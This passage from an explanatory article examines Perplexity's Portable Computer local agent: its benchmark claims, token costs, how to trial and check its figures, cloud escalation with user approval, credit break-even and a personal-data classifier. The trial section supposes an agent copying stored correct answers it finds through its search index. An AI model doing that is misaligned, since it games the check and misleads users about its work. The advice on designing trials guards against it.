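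The statistics also can't correct for a benchmark that happens to suit one side. Perplexity trained PPLX 27B on synthetic tasks modelled on how people use its Computer agent, according to Build Fast with AI's *Perplexity Portable Computer Review* (2026). If the benchmark reflects the same habits, PPLX 27B may do worse on work that Perplexity's customers rarely ask for. Perplexity also set up the rival harnesses, which it presumably knows less well than its own.

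### The cost of the extra tokens

TechSpot doesn't specify whether the token counts for this benchmark, 678,000 for PPLX 27B and 520,000 for Qwen, are totals or averages per task, but averages are much more likely. A total of 520,000 tokens across 53 tasks would be about 9,800 per task, which is less than half of what Willison's pelican drawing took and not enough to read five brokerage statements.

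An average of 520,000 tokens per task is possible even though it exceeds the context window, because token counts for agents often include the whole conversation again each time the model runs. Ten runs with 52,000 tokens of context each would total 520,000. Most of the tokens must be input, because generating all 520,000 with Qwen at the 12 tokens per second that HotHardware reported for the Spark would take 12 hours per task.

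Assuming one token in twenty is output, Qwen would write 26,000 tokens in 36 minutes and PPLX 27B would write 33,900 in 47 minutes, a difference of 11 minutes. The difference could be smaller because Perplexity added multi-token prediction to PPLX 27B, according to SiliconANGLE. If the stock Qwen runs without it in the app, PPLX 27B could finish first.

### BrowseComp and ParseBench-100

The other two benchmarks show much larger leads.

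| Benchmark | Portable Computer | Pi | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (web research) | 66.7% | 50.2% | 43.9% |
| ParseBench-100 (reading documents) | 65.1% | 13.9% | 34.6% |

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find online. OpenRouter's *BrowseComp* explains that every question is meant to take more than one search, and that only the final answer counts. Perplexity used all 1,266, according to Build Fast with AI. With that many questions, the margin of error on Portable Computer's score is under 3 points, so luck doesn't explain leads of 16.5 and 22.8 points.

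A better search engine might explain part of the gap, though. OpenRouter measures how much the search setup contributes to BrowseComp results by keeping the model fixed and changing the search engine, the request format and the number of searches allowed. Search is Perplexity's main business, and it isn't clear from the coverage whether Pi and Hermes used the same engine. If theirs was weaker, users might close some of the gap by giving them a better one.

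The test depends on web search, so the result doesn't apply to offline work. Portable Computer also failed on a third of these difficult questions, so it's wise to open the cited page before relying on an obscure fact it has found.

Perplexity also reported that Portable Computer took 51% less time and used 70% fewer tokens than Pi on BrowseComp, according to gmagazine. tbreak reports that it took 61% less time and used 16% fewer tokens than Hermes on web research. If both comparisons come from the same test, Hermes used just over a third as many tokens as Pi but took about a quarter longer, so token counts are a poor guide to how long a task takes.

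ParseBench-100 appears to be a smaller version of the benchmark described in *ParseBench* (2026), which tests how well software converts about 2,000 pages from business documents into usable text and structure. If the "100" means 100 pages, the margin of error on Portable Computer's score is about 9 points, which is smaller than its leads of 30.5 and 51.2 points.

Pi's score of 13.9% is so low that the harness may not have passed the page images to the model. This is a guess, but if it is right, adding a document-reading tool to Pi could remove much of Portable Computer's advantage.

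A score of 65.1% is also hard to translate into errors on a brokerage statement. The benchmark's developers found that systems good at one part of parsing were often weaker at another, so an average can hide poor results on a particular kind of page. They also left some tasks, such as extracting specific values, for future work. Users with scanned statements or complicated tables should include some in their own trial.

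### Independent evidence

No independent scores for Portable Computer appear to have come out by early December. Build Fast with AI gave the agent 8.3 out of 10 on 31 August, but it relied on Perplexity's results for performance and said it had found no independent reproduction of them. HotHardware said at launch that it planned to test the agent.

The article by ivanusto is titled as a hands-on test on a DGX Spark, but the benchmark it discusses is Perplexity's. According to the article, the app marks PPLX 27B as "recommended" and runs vLLM inside Docker. The simplified Windows setup uses llama.cpp instead, so results from a Spark may not carry over exactly to a Windows PC.

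Perplexity said in August that it planned to release the Local Knowledge Work Bench as open source, but there was no sign of a release by early December. Once the tasks and scoring rules are public, other people can run the same comparison and check whether they find the same leads.

Some independent evidence about the stock Qwen model comes from Tunguz's *birds dont fly like planes neither does ai*, which compared it with the cloud model DeepSeek V4 Flash on 25 venture-capital tasks, such as researching startups and summarising articles. Another model scored the answers for completeness, accuracy and conciseness without being told which model had written them. The stock Qwen model and DeepSeek both averaged 8.0 out of 9. The older Qwen 3.6 35B averaged 7.9, a difference smaller than the 0.16 points by which the judge's scores typically changed when it scored the same answer twice.

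This is encouraging for short tasks, but Qwen used an average of only 369 tokens on each, and a model that writes a good summary can still lose track of a folder of tax documents after forty tool calls. The judge was a DeepSeek model, which may have favoured models from its own family. Speed differed much more than quality, with the cloud model taking an average of 1.1 seconds and Qwen 7.2.

Willison got a worse result on a design task. At its default reasoning setting, Qwen worked for several minutes and produced an attractive animated circle that was "entirely not what I had asked for". He recommends starting with low reasoning or none. The Qwen developers' warning about long agent tasks suggests the opposite, so if the app offers the setting, it's worth trying the same job at two reasoning levels.

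The launch coverage includes no knowledge-work score for Perplexity's cloud agent, so the quality a user gives up by staying local is hard to judge. Perplexity compared local and cloud models on Terminal Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, but that comparison is weak evidence of how well they review investment records.

### A trial on familiar work

The best tasks for a trial are jobs the user has already finished and checked. Twelve is a manageable number. They should resemble the work the agent would do every week, with a few hard cases included. For someone with investment records, they might include:

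- finding one figure in a long document
- adding up a year of fees from twelve statements
- matching holdings across two years of records
- reading a table from a scanned page
- writing a one-page report that cites its sources
- answering a question that the documents can't answer

The last one shows whether the model invents an answer when the information is missing.

Before running anything, the user should write down the correct answers and decide how many mistakes would be acceptable. A summary for private use can miss a minor point, but an unnoticed wrong amount in a tax calculation is unacceptable. The answers and any reports from earlier runs must stay outside any folder the agent can read, because the agent could find them through its search index and copy them.

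Each task should start in a new conversation with the same wording and fresh copies of the files. Running each task three times shows whether a good result was lucky. If a run takes 40 minutes, 36 runs take 24 hours, which fits in a weekend if the agent doesn't need permission partway through.

#### Checking the figures

A correct total isn't enough to pass, because the agent can reach it with a wrong list, for example by missing one $25 fee and counting another $25 fee twice.

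Suppose the statements contain 40 charges and the agent lists 38. Of its entries, 36 are right, one has the wrong amount and one is a duplicate. It leaves out three charges. The agent therefore correctly listed 90% of the charges, and about 95% of its entries are right. Both percentages are worth recording, because some agents miss charges and others add charges that aren't there.

For long reports, the user can check all the largest amounts and a random sample of figures against the cited pages. Even if 30 randomly chosen figures are all correct, the true error rate could be as high as about 10%. If 60 are all correct, it could be as high as about 5%.

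To check whether the agent left out any charges, the user has to pick several source pages at random and look in the report for every charge on them. Checking only the figures in the report can't reveal omissions.

| Possible error | Example | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Double counting | The agent adds a year-end summary to the monthly fees it already includes | Look for equal amounts from different files |
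| Wrong row or column | It takes the year-to-date fee for the monthly one | Open the cited page and read the column heading |
| Wrong sign | It treats a refund in brackets as a charge | Check every refund and negative amount |
| Wrong period | It includes a January fee in the previous year | Sort the list by date |
| False citation | The figure is right but isn't on the cited page | Check the page as well as the amount |
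| Wrong conclusion | It calls a compulsory fee avoidable | Compare the claim with the broker's fee schedule |

Written reports are harder to score consistently. A user can follow Tunguz's method and rescore a few of them a week later without looking at the first scores. If the scores change by a point, a half-point difference between two models means little.

#### Timing the work

The time from request to finished report matters if somebody is waiting for the report. For overnight jobs, the time the user spends working matters more. Suppose a review takes 90 minutes by hand. With the agent, the user spends 5 minutes on the request, 25 checking the report and 10 correcting it, so the agent saves 50 minutes no matter how long it runs. If checking and correcting take 85 minutes, the agent saves no time.

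Linux users can run the same tasks with both PPLX 27B and Qwen. Twelve tasks are enough to detect only a large difference in quality. If there are no ties, one model has to do better on at least ten of them for luck to be an unlikely explanation. If the result is closer, it makes sense to use whichever model finishes sooner.

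## Deciding when to send a step to the cloud

Most steps can stay on the machine. The best ones to send to a cloud model are short questions that are too hard for the local model and that the user can ask without revealing anything private. Sending these questions to the cloud clearly improves results, but by Perplexity's figures it saves no money compared with running some tasks entirely in the cloud. Its main advantage is that the user's files stay on the machine.

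### Reasons to leave the machine

Portable Computer can send web research, browser use, work in connected apps and complex reasoning to the cloud, according to Techzine. A step usually needs the cloud because it depends on current information, or because it requires better reasoning or involves more text than the local model can handle.

A step that only needs current information rarely needs a cloud model, because the local model can read web search results. A larger model becomes useful when the question takes many searches or the sources disagree. NVIDIA says more than 15 frontier models are available for such research or reasoning.

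The case for sending a step to the cloud is strongest when the step needs hard reasoning, because the question is often much shorter than the documents behind it. The case is weakest when there is too much text for the local model, because the cloud model can't open files on the machine and the message has to include everything it needs. Sending the 98,000-token tax folder from the earlier example would expose all the records the user bought the hardware to keep private.

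| Problem | Try this locally first | Send this if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The agent needs a fund's current annual charge | A web search for the fund's prospectus | The fund's name and the question |
| The tax effect of a sale is unclear | The tax authority's instructions, saved in the folder | The amounts and dates, without names or account numbers |
| The folder exceeds the 100,000 tokens the local model handles well | A separate task for each year | A short summary with the private details removed |
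| A script keeps failing | A new conversation with a fresh copy of the file | The error message and the relevant lines of code |

### One escalation from start to finish

Suppose the agent is reviewing the tax folder and finds two funds with high annual charges. The investor would make a taxable gain of $8,000 by selling one and a loss of $5,000 by selling the other. The agent has to work out whether the loss would reduce the tax on the gain.

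1. **The user has enabled cloud help.** Without this, the agent has to finish with the local model. Tom's Guide notes that users don't have to write rules about which steps go where.
2. **The local model judges that it needs help.** It drafts a question for the cloud model, such as whether the loss can offset the gain if the investor moves the money into similar, cheaper funds.
3. **A classifier checks the draft for personal data.** A classifier is a small model that sorts text into categories. This one looks for details such as names and account numbers.
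4. **The user reads the text and approves or refuses the transfer.** Approval covers only this one transfer, so a later question needs a new prompt.
5. **The cloud model returns advice.** It has no access to the user's files or tools. It might warn that US tax rules disallow a loss if the investor buys substantially the same investment within 30 days before or after the sale.
6. **The local agent acts on the advice.** It searches the statements for purchases in that period, including dividends that the broker automatically reinvested.

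The cloud model supplies the rule and the local agent checks the dates, so no statement has to leave the machine.

The second step is the least dependable because it relies on the local model to detect when it needs help. If the model is confidently wrong about the 30-day rule, it won't request help and the user won't see a prompt, so a task that runs without prompts can still produce a wrong answer. For important decisions, the user can ask for a second opinion on a particular step. NVIDIA also describes an option to switch between local and cloud models, which would help when the local model doesn't request help.

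The fourth step depends on the user reading the whole message, because a message can identify someone without naming them. A job title, a small town and the exact sale price of a house may be enough together. Rounded amounts often produce an equally useful answer. In the tax question, the adviser needs the fact that the gain is larger than the loss, but not the exact dollar amounts.

### Terminal-Bench 2.1

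Perplexity tested this arrangement on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with Qwen 3.8 27B as the local model and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as the adviser. The last column below divides the cloud cost by the increase in solved tasks over Qwen alone.

| Setup | Tasks solved | Estimated cloud cost per task | Cloud cost per additional task solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone, fully local | 59.6% | $0 | – |
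| Qwen with Opus 5 as adviser | 73.0% | $0.415 | $3.10 |
| Opus 5 alone | 82.4% | $0.65 | $2.85 |

Opus 5 alone scored 22.8 points higher than Qwen alone. With Opus 5 as adviser, Qwen gained 13.4 points, closing 59% of that gap at 64% of the cost of using Opus 5 throughout.

That sounds like a reasonable bargain, but a much cruder method does as well. Suppose the user sends a random 64% of tasks entirely to Opus 5 and runs the rest locally. The average cost is the same as with the adviser, and the expected score is:

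**59.6 + 0.64 × 22.8 ≈ 74%**

This is about one point higher than the adviser's score. The difference is too small to mean much, since Terminal-Bench's public leaderboard lists margins of about two points either way for individual results. But the adviser is no cheaper on these figures.

Using an adviser does have a privacy advantage over random selection, which gives the cloud model everything it needs for 64% of the tasks, including any private files. With an adviser, the files stay on the machine and only approved messages leave it. But those messages may still contain a lot. The adviser's bill was nearly two-thirds of the cost of having Opus 5 do everything, which suggests that it read long questions, wrote long answers or gave advice many times per task. A user who approves twenty long messages during one job may end up sending most of a document in pieces.

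When privacy isn't a concern, a better way to save money is to try every task locally, check the result and send only the failures to the cloud. Qwen alone failed 40.4% of the tasks on this benchmark. If those tasks cost the average amount, rerunning them with Opus 5 would cost about $0.26 per task, averaged over the whole set. Hard tasks probably cost more than average, but the total shouldn't exceed the $0.65 per task for sending everything. The combined score should be at least as high as Opus 5's alone, because the user keeps Qwen's successes and adds any task that only Opus 5 can solve.

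This works only if the user can tell which results are wrong. The benchmark has automatic tests for that, but someone reviewing a tax report has to check the figures by hand.

Nvidia reports bigger savings from a different approach. NeMo Switchyard, its open-source library for developers, sends each step of an agent's work to the model that best balances accuracy, speed and cost. In Nvidia's internal tests, it matched a frontier model's task completion for roughly a third of the cost of using Claude Opus 4.8 alone. The comparison uses an older Claude model and different tests, so it doesn't show that Switchyard would beat Perplexity's adviser. But it suggests that handing whole steps to a suitable model can be cheaper than having two models work on the same step.

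Scores on this benchmark also depend on the harness. On the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 83.4% of the tasks in OpenAI's own harness, Codex CLI, but 78.2% in another, Terminus 2. Opus 5 might score somewhat higher or lower in a different harness from the one Perplexity used.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since August, so sending a step to the cloud may now help more than Perplexity's figures suggest. The choice of cloud model matters more on hard problems. Claude Opus 4.8 and the newer Claude Fable 5 are only about four points apart on Terminal-Bench 2.1 when both run in Anthropic's Claude Code harness. On the much harder version 3.0, Terminal-Bench reports 21.1% for Opus 4.8 and 33.8% for Fable 5. Since the steps sent to the cloud should be the hard ones, it makes sense to use the strongest cloud model available. A cheaper one might not do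 much better than the local model.

### Credits and the break-even point

Perplexity sells 100 credits for $1. Its help page lists typical credit ranges for four sizes of task, but has two different ranges for light tasks, the smallest size. The range is 15 to 70 credits in a summary near the top and 100 to 350 in the table below it. Opus 5's estimated $0.65 per benchmark task would be 65 credits if Perplexity added no markup, which fits the lower range. But benchmark tasks differ from office work, so the discrepancy remains unexplained.

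The credit price gives a rough idea of how many cloud tasks a machine has to replace before it pays for itself:

**tasks needed = price of the machine ÷ (cloud price per task × share of tasks finished locally)**

The table uses the October price of $6,995 for a DGX Spark with 128 GB of memory and assumes that the local agent finishes every task.

| Size of task | Credits in the cloud | Price in the cloud | Tasks needed to recover $6,995 |
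|---|---|---|---|
| Light, according to the summary | 15–70 | $0.15–0.70 | 10,000–47,000 |
| Light, according to the table | 100–350 | $1.00–3.50 | 2,000–7,000 |
| Complex, such as a multistep report | 350–950 | $3.50–9.50 | 740–2,000 |
| Heavy, such as a pitch deck with research and code | 875–2,275 | $8.75–22.75 | 310–800 |
| Mega, such as a large data project or video production | 2,400–9,800 | $24–98 | 70–290 |

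A 27-billion-parameter model is unlikely to replace the cloud agent on its largest jobs, so the bottom row is the least realistic, though also the most tempting. A review of a tax folder is closer to a complex task. At $6.50 per review, the middle of that range, the Spark has to replace 1,076 reviews to pay for itself. That would take a little over four years for someone who runs one every working day, or about ten months for an office that runs five a day.

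Failures make the wait longer. If a quarter of the local reviews are unusable and the user repeats them in the cloud, the number of reviews needed rises from 1,076 to 1,435. The cloud agent also fails, and Perplexity restores the credits when an error on its side stops a task, but not when the task finishes and the user dislikes the result.

The formula leaves out electricity, which makes little difference. A Spark running at its rated 240 watts uses about 4 cents of electricity an hour, assuming a price of 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. The formula also leaves out the $20 Pro subscription, which a user needs either way.

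The user's time matters much more. If a local report takes ten minutes longer to check and correct than a cloud report, and the user's time is worth $40 an hour, the extra time costs $6.67, which is more than the $6.50 saved in credits. The machine would never pay for itself on that kind of work. For jobs that can't run overnight, waiting time adds to the cost.

The Spark takes much longer to pay for itself when it uses the adviser. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, this setup saved only 23.5 cents per task compared with Opus 5 alone. At that rate, the Spark would have to run almost 30,000 tasks to recover its price, and the results would be worse. Few people should buy a Spark just to save on credits, but someone who already owns a suitable RTX card saves money from the first task that succeeds locally.

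Subscribers on the $200 Max plan save less by working locally. The plan includes 10,000 credits a month, enough for about 15 complex tasks. Unused monthly credits expire, so these subscribers save nothing until they have used up the allowance.

Pro includes no monthly credits, but it is still the cheaper plan for occasionally sending steps to the cloud. Pro plus 10,000 purchased credits costs $120, which is $80 less than Max with the same number of credits. Buying more doesn't change the difference. The first month can be an exception because new Max subscribers may get 35,000 bonus credits, compared with 4,000 on Pro. Both bonuses expire after 30 days.

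Automatic purchases are off by default. Anyone who turns them on should also set the monthly limit, particularly if the agent works unattended.

### Who can give permission

Permission prompts suit people who work with their own data, because nobody else has to agree to share it. For example, an investor can choose to let a cloud model see a rounded version of their capital gains.

At a company, the person using the computer often doesn't own the data. Aman Mahapatra and Justin Greis, two critics of the design, object that a permission prompt lets users approve transfers that an administrator needs to ban. Even when the app works as designed, an accountant with a deadline could approve sending out client records that the firm has promised never to share.

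Perplexity defends leaving the decision to the user. In Engadget's *Perplexity's Hybrid Compute splits sensitive tasks between cloud and local AI*, Jon Staff, who oversees the company's Mac products, described privacy, cost and quality as a sliding scale and said that "the user needs to be able to decide what solution fits for them". Staff was talking about Perplexity's Mac feature, but Portable Computer follows the same principle. It sends nothing to a cloud model without a click from the user, which also protects users from accidental transfers.

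For regulated work, the critics have the stronger argument. A careful employee can use the prompt well, but the company can't rely on every employee to be careful every time. Many confidentiality agreements also don't let an employee consent on a client's behalf.

By early December there was no sign that administrators could block escalation outright. The closest control is a spending limit, which administrators can set for each tier of seats (paid user accounts), according to Perplexity's *How credits work for enterprise organizations*. A very low limit might stop some escalations, but it protects data poorly. A task can push an account's credit balance below zero, after which Perplexity may invoice the organisation. A short question containing a client's tax number also costs very little, so it could fit within almost any limit above zero.

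The Windows release in September doesn't seem to have changed this. Geekzone still described the control as asking the user before information leaves the device. OpenShell, the Nvidia sandbox that Perplexity is adding on Windows, can restrict network access, and a company might eventually use it to enforce a ban. An administrator would first have to check that OpenShell's rules cover Perplexity's own connection to the cloud models as well as the agent's tools.

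Companies that need to be certain now that no step goes to the cloud can use a firewall to block the machine from reaching Perplexity's servers, though this would probably also stop web search and might interfere with sign-in. Disconnecting the machine is simpler if the work doesn't need a network. Companies could also run the stock Qwen model in a different agent that has no cloud models configured.

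A company that allows some transfers should decide in advance what employees may send. A rule such as "no client documents, names or account numbers" is easier to follow than "use good judgement". A few trial tasks with invented client records would show whether the prompts display enough text for employees to apply the rule.

### Hybrid Compute on the Mac

Hybrid Compute, a feature Perplexity launched for Macs in September 2026, works in the opposite direction. It starts a task in the cloud and sends the sensitive parts to a local model.

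The system Perplexity announced in June would split tasks between device and cloud without users having to decide in advance where the processing happened (Riethmüller, *Perplexity automatically distributes AI computing power between device and cloud*). The released version gives users more control. When a user adds files, a classifier looks for sensitive content and suggests what to keep on the Mac. The user can then correct the selection and choose the models. *Perplexity can now split your tasks between the cloud and local AI* (Android Authority, 2026) reports that users can also ignore the suggestion and upload everything.

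Engadget gives the example of a lawyer who wants to compare a client's case with existing case law. The local model would read the client's files, and a frontier model such as Opus 5 would do the rest. The local model can be Google's small Gemma 4 E4B or either of two versions of Qwen 3.6 35B, one of which Perplexity trained further. The feature needs a Mac with Apple silicon and macOS 15, and Perplexity recommends at least 32 GB of memory.

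Hybrid Compute should usually give better results than a small model working alone, because a frontier model does most of the work. But when asked whether Perplexity had compared it with an all-cloud system, Staff told Engadget that a fully frontier result would "almost always be better".

Starting in the cloud is riskier for privacy. If Portable Computer's classifier misses an account number, the user may still spot it in the outgoing message, but if the classifier on the Mac misses one in a 30-page file, the user has to find it there before the upload. Privacy then depends almost entirely on how well the classifier works.

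#### The personal-data classifier

According to its model card, Perplexity's *pplx-pii-masking-MLX* is an Apple silicon version of the company's personal-data classifier. It has about 600 million parameters and takes up 779 MB. One part labels each token to mark where personal information begins and ends, and another classifies the whole conversation as sensitive or not.

Perplexity tested the classifier on 13,479 documents. It missed about a quarter of the characters in personal information (74.8% recall), and 59% of the characters it marked as personal weren't (41% precision). False alarms are safer than misses, but having many of them makes real warnings easier to overlook.

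Gear Live (2026) reports from Perplexity's own figures that the classifier's recall was about 97% on short passages but only about 69% on documents longer than 10,000 characters. A 1,500-word brokerage statement is close to that length and a tax return can be much longer, so the classifier is weakest on the kind of file that people most want to keep private.

How much this matters depends on what the app does after it detects a personal detail. Suppose a long document contains ten such details and the classifier has a 69% chance of catching each one, independently of the others. The chance of catching all ten is only about 2%, so an app that removed the details it caught and uploaded the rest would almost always leak something private. But the chance of catching at least one is over 99.9%, so an app that kept the whole file on the Mac after a single detection would rarely leak anything. These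 percentages are only illustrative, since the published recall is measured in characters and a classifier often misses similar details together, but they show that keeping back whole files is much safer than removing individual details.

Hybrid Compute seems to flag both whole files and specific information within them. Engadget describes the classifier as suggesting "files and information" to keep on the computer. Users with long documents would be wise to keep the entire file local, even if the app highlights only one line.

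A single score can also hide important weaknesses. Perplexity reports that a classifier had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 53% on the company's own 13,479 documents. The same classifier scored 95% on another set of 47,728 documents.

*REDACT* (2026) notes that such a classifier can score highly overall and still fail badly on one type of information. It might recognise names but miss national identification numbers, or work well in English and poorly in Hindi. The paper's benchmark is designed to expose these failures and covers 51 types of personal information in 25 languages. Perplexity's overall figures don't show how well its classifier would find account numbers on an American tax form, for instance.

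A Mac user can test this with a long document that has invented details on different pages, such as a name, address, tax number and account number. The review screen should flag the file before anything goes to the cloud, and the user can then cancel the task. If the classifier misses the tax number three times out of five, the user should choose by hand which files stay local.

Checking afterwards what left the machine also helps, but most customers can't do this independently. Enterprise accounts get audit logs that trace where information went, according to Gear Live, while everyone else mostly has to trust Perplexity's description. Portable Computer may use a different version of the classifier, and its recall there is unknown. It is safer for users to treat the classifier as a second check and read each outgoing message as if nothing else had screened it.
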